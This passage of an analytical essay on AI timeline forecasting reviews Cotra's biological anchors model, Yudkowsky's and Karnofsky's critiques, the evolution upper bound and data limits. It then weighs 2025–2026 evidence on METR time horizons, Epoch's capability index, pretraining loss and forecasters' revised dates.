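She thought a reserve of 25% would also be defensible, but couldn't see how anyone would defend 50%. Raising it to 25% would lower the best-guess probability of arrival by 2100 to about 65% and move the median from 2052 into the 2060s. At the measured growth rate of 10.7x a year, the same increase would delay the median by only about two years.

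One of her reasons for keeping the reserve small was that AlphaStar learned to play StarCraft with less computation in its whole training run than animal brains perform in a second. Another was that even experts can't say with confidence what a training run nearly twenty orders of magnitude larger would fail to do. That is a good reason not to rule out success, but little reason to be 90% sure of it.

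A requirement above all the anchors is still a finite amount of compute, however. In Cotra's model, compute levels off before reaching it, but in a model with faster growth or higher ceilings it might not. If no amount of compute would be enough, changing the growth assumptions would not help.

### Yudkowsky's objection

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) argues that estimates based on biology, from Moravec's to those in Cotra's report for Open Philanthropy, are almost no help in predicting when general AI will arrive. He says the date depends on how much compute is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much compute they would need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot the first on a graph but not the second, and they know almost nothing about the third.

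Biology gives a single data point about the third, the brain, whose design is very different from a computer's. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that general AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because chips and neurons use energy so differently. Yudkowsky thought the difference in how they use computation would be just as large.

Cotra did assume that better algorithms would halve the compute requirement every two to three years. Yudkowsky replied that future developers will use a different method rather than a more efficient version of the training procedure she imagined. He tested her assumption of smooth progress by applying it to the past. If it were right, researchers using only techniques from before the transformer should have been able to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with about twice its compute. With 2006 techniques, they should have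 been able to play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players a decade later.

He found both implausible. In 2006 researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks with many layers, and a larger network usually wasn't much better. The winning 2007 entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 models because there was no standard way to turn more compute into one much better model.

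In the crossing condition, algorithmic progress divides the requirement by a growing number. If the requirement with a given method is infinite, it stays infinite however large that number gets. A new method can make it finite in a single step, and past rates of improvement don't show when that will happen.

Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of the LSTM with the transformer bears on the GPT-2 example. Switching to the transformer reduced the compute needed by far more than a factor of two, but the reduction was finite, at least at the levels of performance they tested. It was larger for the harder target, as one would expect if the LSTM eventually stops being usable.

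Yudkowsky also thought that a skilled designer could build a mind with less computation than the brain uses, because neurons are slow and imprecise. But he suspected that GPT-3's design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. The imaginary Open Philanthropy objects that the forecast can't be both too late and based on a route that doesn't work. Yudkowsky concedes that this is partly fair, but replies that the biological estimate is very weak evidence about the date and that he has other reasons to expect an earlier one. In terms of the formula, he believed that $q$ was high but that $N(t)$ would rise quickly.

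A new method matters more when compute is growing slowly. Yudkowsky estimated that gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, had already cut the requirement by ten orders of magnitude compared with repeating evolution. Another cut of that size could bring forward the date when available compute meets the requirement by up to 24 years at the growth rate Cotra assumed before compute reaches her ceilings, but by less than ten years if compute grows 10.7x a year.

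The usefulness of a compute forecast also depends on whether more compute itself leads to new methods. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) cites a reply in which the researcher Carl Shulman argued that people find the best algorithms for a given level of compute fairly soon after they have the compute. If so, $N(t)$ also rises with compute, and a compute forecast is informative even when today's methods fail. The paper also cites Jennifer Lin, a reviewer of Cotra's report, who could imagine the necessary breakthroughs taking well over 30 years.

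### Karnofsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led Open Philanthropy, replied that Cotra's report bounds the arrival date and doesn't try to pinpoint it. He agreed that nobody was likely to build transformative AI by brute-force training on very long tasks, but argued that once that route is affordable, somebody can take it or a cheaper one. Its cost is therefore a soft upper limit, and a new paradigm would only bring the date forward. Cotra had made the same argument in the report, although she treated her result as a central estimate because other obstacles could cause delays.

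On this reading, Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two thirds by 2100. He added that he would find it hard to understand another forecaster's view if it fell outside 10% to 50% for 2036 or 25% to 75% for 2060.

The reply answers the complaint that Cotra ignored new paradigms. It doesn't remove the cap, because the compute needed for the brute-force route limits the date only if that route works. Karnofsky thought that something not too far from GPT-3's design probably would work, given decades of further innovation, while Yudkowsky thought it probably wouldn't. So their disagreement was about $q$, which takes up only a small part of Yudkowsky's essay.

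As of late 2026, Karnofsky looks right about the method and Yudkowsky about the date. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds no paradigm shift of the kind Yudkowsky seemed to expect. The clearest break in the trend since 2020 came in 2024, when developers began letting models reason at length before answering, but Alexander doesn't count it as a new paradigm. Systems descended from GPT-3 now complete software tasks that take people many hours, though they have had so much additional training that nobody has really tested Yudkowsky's prediction about the exact design. This progress is good evidence against an early stall, and so for a lower $q$, but it can't rule out a later stall.

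Yudkowsky's argument for earlier dates has held up better. He reasoned that either deep learning would succeed soon or researchers would find something better before the 2050s. Alexander concludes that deep learning did succeed soon, and says current forecasts range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. In an earlier essay, *Biological Anchors*, Alexander recalls that Yudkowsky, not entirely seriously, offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030.

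Karnofsky's upper limits still stand, but they are now too loose to be very useful. His lower limits have held up less well, since many serious forecasters now put more than 50% on a date before 2036. It is still unclear whether the brain estimates were irrelevant. Cotra's medium-horizon requirement gives a date of about 2030, assuming the measured growth rate and no ceilings. If general AI arrives around then, her estimate will look informative, but fast growth would make several other requirements look nearly as good.

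### Evolution as an upper bound

The argument for an upper limit is most persuasive for the evolution anchor. Evolution produced human intelligence, so anyone with enough compute to repeat it should be able to do the same without understanding how minds work. Cotra's figure of $10^{41}$ FLOP counts only the computation in animals' nervous systems.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere accepted the argument but not the figure. Neurons respond to what an animal sees and touches, so repeating evolution also requires simulating the world around the animals. Sempere didn't know how detailed that world would have to be, and thought it could add anything from a negligible amount of compute to many orders of magnitude. He recommended only small changes to people's forecasts.

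The answer depends mostly on whether the animals can share a world. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that running a single world of the computer game Minecraft, one of Sempere's examples, for a billion years would take about $5 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, which is negligible next to $10^{41}$. Kokotajlo suggested using about as much compute for the environment as for the neurons. Spread over the Earth's surface, this would give every ten-metre square roughly the power of a high-end graphics card. But if it were divided among the $10^{21}$ worms in Cotra's estimate, each would get only about 10,000 FLOP/s. Giving each worm a tenth of a graphics card would raise the total by seven orders of magnitude.

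| Estimate | FLOP | Change in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Energy reaching Earth, used as efficiently as the human body uses it | $2 \times 10^{40}$ | −0.7 |
| Cotra's count of neural computation, with or without one shared Minecraft world | $10^{41}$ | 0 |
| Energy reaching Earth, with more efficient use | $10^{45}$ | +4 |
| Cotra's count, if evolution was very lucky | up to $10^{47}$ | up to +6 |
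| A tenth of a graphics card for every worm | $10^{48}$ | +7 |
| Every atom in every living thing and its surroundings | $10^{60}$ | +19 |

The "very lucky" row allows for a selection effect. People can only find themselves on a planet where evolution produced intelligence, so its success here doesn't show that a second attempt would succeed. If only one attempt in a million succeeds, a developer should expect to need a million attempts. Ahuja and Schmidt also report a counterargument that this correction may be unnecessary if the important abilities all evolved within the last ten million years.

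The energy estimates don't resolve Sempere's objection. They limit how much computation nature could have done, but simulating a physical process can take far more energy than the process itself, as Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledge. The $10^{60}$ figure, by contrast, assumes too much detail, since evolution surely didn't need every atom in every animal to behave exactly as it did.

In Cotra's forecast, even a small error in this bound can change the chance of arrival by 2100. With her growth rates and ceilings, effective compute for the evolution anchor reaches only about $2 \times 10^{41}$ FLOP by then. If repeating evolution takes more than twice the compute she estimates, it is out of reach this century. The median hardly moves, because the evolution anchor is already far above it and has only 10% of the probability. The chance of arrival by 2100 falls by at most ten percentage points.

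The indirect effect could be larger. The evolution anchor is a large part of why only 10% is reserved for requirements beyond the model, so someone who stops trusting it should probably raise that reserve, which would move the median. Doubts about the anchor matter less to forecasters who expect general AI around 2030, because they rely on today's methods continuing to work and nobody expects to repeat evolution by then.

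### Data as a separate constraint

Cotra's requirement is the amount of computation training would take if developers had all the data they needed. Dividing the medium-horizon requirement by the model's $10^{16}$ FLOP per subjective second gives $3 \times 10^{18}$ seconds, or nearly 100 billion years of experience. GPT-3's training text amounts to about 3,000 years of reading. Buying more chips supplies the missing experience only if the chips can also generate useful experience, for example in simulations.

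If training needs both compute and data, it becomes possible at the later of two dates:

$$t^* = \max(t_C,\, t_D),$$

where $t_C$ is when compute is sufficient and $t_D$ is when data are. Suppose compute would be sufficient in 2030 and data in 2033. With effective compute growing 10.7x a year, the compute requirement could be 1,000 times higher without delaying general AI at all. The requirement then hardly matters, but faster growth in compute wouldn't help either.

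Kokotajlo has argued that Cotra's framework can handle this case. A forecaster who thinks data are the bottleneck can move most of the probability to very high compute requirements, then lower those requirements over time at the rate data collection improves. This gives a date, but the date now depends mainly on the trend in data collection, which Cotra's report does not estimate.

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 has no separate term for data, which amounts to assuming that data improve in step with algorithms. Lifland used his judgement to adjust for this outside the model, moving his median for an automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032. The adjustment was mainly for unknown errors in the model and possible data bottlenecks, so data account for only part of the year and a half. At 10.7x growth a year, a 35-fold increase in the compute requirement would cause at least as long a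 delay. Lifland expected data to matter most if developers can't fully rely on AI-generated data.

The data shortage would be worst for skills that take months to judge, such as running a long project, because each attempt yields little feedback. Cotra listed several ways around this. People can approve or correct individual steps, models can imitate experts, and skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones. Each would reduce the need for both compute and data, because both depend on how long a model must work before its trainers can judge the result. If these methods fail, it will take longer to reach both the compute and the data required.

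## What recent data say about the growth curve

If some finite amount of compute and data is enough for general AI, the growth curve determines how far an error in estimating that amount moves the forecast date. Most measurements from 2025 and 2026 show AI improving faster than it did before 2024, but they are less clear on whether it is still speeding up.

Nearly all of these data measure capability, because nobody outside the leading companies can observe effective compute directly. The $1/g$ rule also applies to capability.

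### Three curves that look alike

Suppose the time horizon of the best AI grows from one hour to 48 hours in 20 months. At the pace METR first reported, one doubling every seven months, it would have reached only about seven hours. The extra growth could come from a faster exponential, with a doubling every 3.6 months, or from a single jump halfway through, with the old pace before and after. Or the horizon could be following the AI 2027 rule, in which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

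| Growth of the time horizon | After 10 months | After 20 months | After 40 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One jump, otherwise doubling every 7 months | 3 hours before the jump, 18 after | 48 hours | 2 months of work |
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 7 hours | 48 hours | just over a year of work |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 5 hours | 48 hours | 950 years of work |

During the first 20 months, the two smooth curves differ by at most a third. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, was 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. Errors of that size would hide the difference between the curves for about another seven months. The jump should be easier to see, but it could fall between two releases, and only a few models set records in such a short period.

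### Time-horizon doubling times

METR's original estimate of a seven-month doubling time covered 2019 to 2025. METR also noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, but according to *METR Time Horizons*, that estimate rested on only six data points. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. This shortening could be the start of a superexponential curve, but Greenblatt concluded only that progress was perhaps 50% faster than before.

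In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first figure for the new tasks includes old estimates for the earliest models. The doubling time is shorter for more recent periods, as it would be if growth were accelerating. But a single speedup in 2024 would produce the same pattern, because the longer periods average slow years with fast ones.

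The choice of tasks also affects the trend. With the new set, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Changes like these shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the human time for the rest.

In METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate a doubling time of about 3.6 months. That is roughly twice the original pace on a logarithmic scale, but slower than the 89 days (2.9 months) METR reported in January. If the 10% rule had held in between, the current doubling time would have fallen by about a quarter, though an average over several years would have fallen by less. The November report used new and harder tasks, so the longer doubling time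 isn't good evidence of a slowdown.

Forecasters have had to predict growth without knowing which pace would last. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes one such forecast. When the record time horizon was about five hours, she predicted what it would be at the end of 2026. The old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she raised her median to 24 in case the faster pace was real, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after the previous record-holder, then reached about 12 hours. Her median may prove less wrong than the title suggests, since public models had reached up to 27 hours by November, but that figure comes from the harder tasks, so it isn't a fair test of her prediction.

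The case for a slowdown has held up less well. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's data in early 2026 and found that its inflection point, where growth starts to level off, had already passed. If the horizon itself follows such a curve, it was by then more than half its maximum and could not double again. But the measured horizon has grown about fivefold since late 2025.

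Ge and colleagues also proposed that basic and reasoning abilities improve along separate curves, with an inflection in the near future. That version is harder to reject because a new source of progress can keep overall ability growing after an old one levels off.

All these doubling times come mainly from software tasks whose answers a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes how METR's November report added some work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If general AI depends on abilities like these, the growth rate that matters for its date could be much slower than the one on METR's graph.

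### Broader measures of capability

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight growth curves on four measures of AI capabilities. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date. The measures were the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale; the logarithm of METR's time horizon; an index of mathematics tests; and an index based on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early part of the record, used it to predict the next six months, and repeated the test with a slightly longer record.

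Three of the four measures showed a clear speed-up. The best fit across them was two straight lines, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and one for other models. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several accelerating curves did about as well on individual measures, and a six-month test is weak evidence about which curve will be right in five years.

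WeirdML showed no speed-up. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't trained their models for these conditions. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a speed-up. The three measures that did speed up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful attempts) easiest. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence about general AI than agreement among three unrelated measures would be.

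The best score on the index has risen almost linearly since September 2024. Epoch AI puts the rise at 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The best score went from 136.6 for o1-mini in September 2024 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025, and then to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. That is about 15 points a year in both periods, so progress had become faster but wasn't accelerating.

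The scores from November 2026 are above the trend of 14 points a year, which would have put the frontier at 167 or 168. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 in its newsletter of 11 November, and reported a week later that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. The frontier was therefore about half a year ahead of the trend. From June to November it rose at about 27 points a year, but that rate is calculated from only two scores, and the June score alone has an error margin of about three points either way.

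If the steeper line continues, an error in the estimated requirement will shift the arrival date half as much as it did on the old line. A requirement ten points higher delays arrival by 20 months at 6 points a year, by less than nine months at 14 points a year, and by just over four months at 28.

### A sudden fall in pretraining loss

The most dramatic change is in pretraining loss, a measure that doesn't depend on benchmarks. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Its loss, or log-perplexity, is lower when it gives higher probabilities to the text that actually follows. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that progress on this measure is the key to understanding progress in AI, because other techniques mostly make use of the intelligence that pretraining creates. Pachocki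 also published OpenAI's own figures.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, who now works at METR, Denain and Cunningham analysed the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of the company's own code, which the models hadn't seen in training. They fitted two straight lines to the losses and estimated from the data where the lines met. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

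The usual scaling law makes this even more surprising. It relates loss $L$ to effective compute in pretraining, $C$, by

$$L = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha},$$

where $L_\infty$ is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants. If $C$ grows by $g$ orders of magnitude a year, loss falls at the rate

$$-\frac{dL}{dt} = \alpha\,g\,\ln 10\,(L - L_\infty).$$

The bracket shrinks as models improve, so steady growth in compute should make the loss fall more and more slowly. For the loss to fall seven times faster, $g$ has to be more than seven times higher. If effective pretraining compute had been growing tenfold a year until 2026, it would now have to be growing more than ten-million-fold a year. That is hard to believe, so either OpenAI's effective pretraining compute had been growing much more slowly than tenfold a year, or the measurement or the formula is misleading.

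There is good evidence that progress in pretraining had been slow. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. The slower line takes three and a half years to fall by that much, although the two models came out only months apart. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss then differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later.

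In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) therefore proposed that OpenAI was catching up. The company had failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for two years, and its president described the model released around the February break as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research and then used computing power it already had for several larger runs. Loss had fallen to about 0.76 in a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics in 2026, an average fall of only about 0.04 a year since GPT-4. If gw is right, the steep fall should end when the backlog runs out. Pachocki, by contrast, thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027.

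The measurements have limits. OpenAI says it tested the models on only a small amount of text, and it may not have corrected for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how its models divide text into pieces. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, according to Mowshowitz, who doubts it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published a similar curve for Anthropic and pointed out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning.

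That omission matters a great deal. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. At 14 points a year, that gap equals more than a year and a half of progress. Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that among open-weight models, which anyone can download, scores on Epoch AI's index rose at the same loss about half as fast as the best open-weight score.

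A sevenfold change in the slope of the loss doesn't mean that general AI is approaching seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers noticed no similar break in either Epoch AI's index or METR's own. They tentatively suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as long chains of reasoning. A model with better pretraining wouldn't score correspondingly higher if it gained less from thinking for longer.

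### Faster growth or accelerating growth

These measurements are easy to misread because faster growth and accelerating growth both bring the arrival date forward but have different effects on how much the compute requirement matters. Suppose effective compute used to grow by an order of magnitude a year. In the second row of the table, the growth rate doubles once and then stays constant. In the third, it doubles, and each further order of magnitude then takes 20% less time than the last.

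| Growth of effective compute | Requirement 4 orders of magnitude away | Requirement 8 orders of magnitude away | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 4 years | 8 years | 4 years |
| Pace doubles once | 2 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| Pace doubles and keeps rising | 1.5 years | 2.1 years | 7 months |

The strongest evidence that growth might keep accelerating comes from inside Anthropic. METR's researchers had unusual access to the company in October 2026 and concluded that its AI was improving at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives their range of uncertainty as 1.3x to 3x. METR's researchers guessed that AI's help with research accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. If so, better AI should speed up research further. But outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic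 redacted a majority of the most informative evidence, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, offers a simpler explanation. OpenAI's scores on Epoch AI's index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores showed no change then, but doubled their pace in late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, and the overall frontier didn't double its pace twice. Nobody credited AI research assistants with the 2024 change, since they weren't good enough yet, so Anthropic's later speedup may be the same gain from reinforcement learning, arriving a year later.

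This is a good reason not to add the two speed-ups together and call the result acceleration, but it doesn't explain why METR, having seen the redacted evidence, attributed most of the change to AI. The data that METR could publish also fit a mixture of a jump and faster growth. dprkay (2026) replotted them in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that they fit a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. In that case, the jump would bring every date forward equally, and only the faster growth would reduce the delay that each order of magnitude adds.

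Davidson (2026) asks in *Updates from METR report* whether the feedback loop is strong enough to accelerate progress when computing power is fixed. He divides the loop into three steps.

- **Better AI provides more research labour.** He considers this much stronger than he used to, because the amount of labour grew quickly while capability rose by only about two years' worth of normal progress.
- **More labour produces more research.** Progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour barely helps. But a shortage of compute for experiments could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.
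- **More research produces better AI.** He thinks this is a bit stronger than he had thought, since some of the recent progress apparently came more easily than before.

Davidson takes METR's findings as strong evidence for earlier automation of AI research but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards, and says it "could still go either way". That also seems a fair reading of the public data. A one-time increase in growth explains most of the record since 2024. The scores of November 2026 may be the start of a second increase. To show that the first increase wasn't the last, a company that had already switched to reasoning models would have to speed up again.

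### How forecasters changed their dates in 2026

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts three times during the year. The April revision moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, which the project attributes partly to its switch to METR's new task set. Kokotajlo had also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder needs, from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

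In a simple calculation with steady doublings, the faster growth rate matters more than the lower requirement. Going from a one-hour horizon to three years of work takes 69 months at the old rate and 50 at Kokotajlo's new one. Lowering the requirement to one year then saves only six more. The real model includes acceleration, which makes both savings smaller. Lifland's date moved about as far as Kokotajlo's without any such change in the requirement, which also suggests that faster growth explains most of the April revision.

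The August revision changed the requirement side of the model by adding coding speed-ups and revenue as anchors. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) report in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecast dates became only slightly earlier, although they felt more confident in them.

In November, forecasts for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher moved sharply earlier. Such a system would be good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Of the forecasters, Kokotajlo had expected it soonest, with even odds that it would arrive before 2029. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now all expect it in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

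They changed their minds because of METR's estimate for Anthropic. If AI is responsible for 80% of a doubling in pace, it has sped up progress by a factor of $2^{0.8}$, or about 1.7. The AI 2027 scenario reached that level five months later. The revision mainly changed the estimate of growth, but it also affected the estimate of the distance left to cover. An AI that already speeds up research this much is probably further along the path to automating it, as Davidson also concluded. The revision therefore depends heavily on one redacted study of one company, in which the speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3x to 3x.

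Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, June 2026).

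The forecasts differ partly because automating AI research is a much narrower milestone than automating every office job. The panel also answered before METR's findings about Anthropic. But the AI Futures Project gives roughly even odds that AI will match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028, a milestone about as demanding as the panel's. If effective compute kept growing 10.7x a year, it would increase by some twenty orders of magnitude in the two decades between the two forecasts. Estimates of the compute needed could hardly differ by that much, so the panel's dates make sense only if growth slows a great deal or today's methods fall short.
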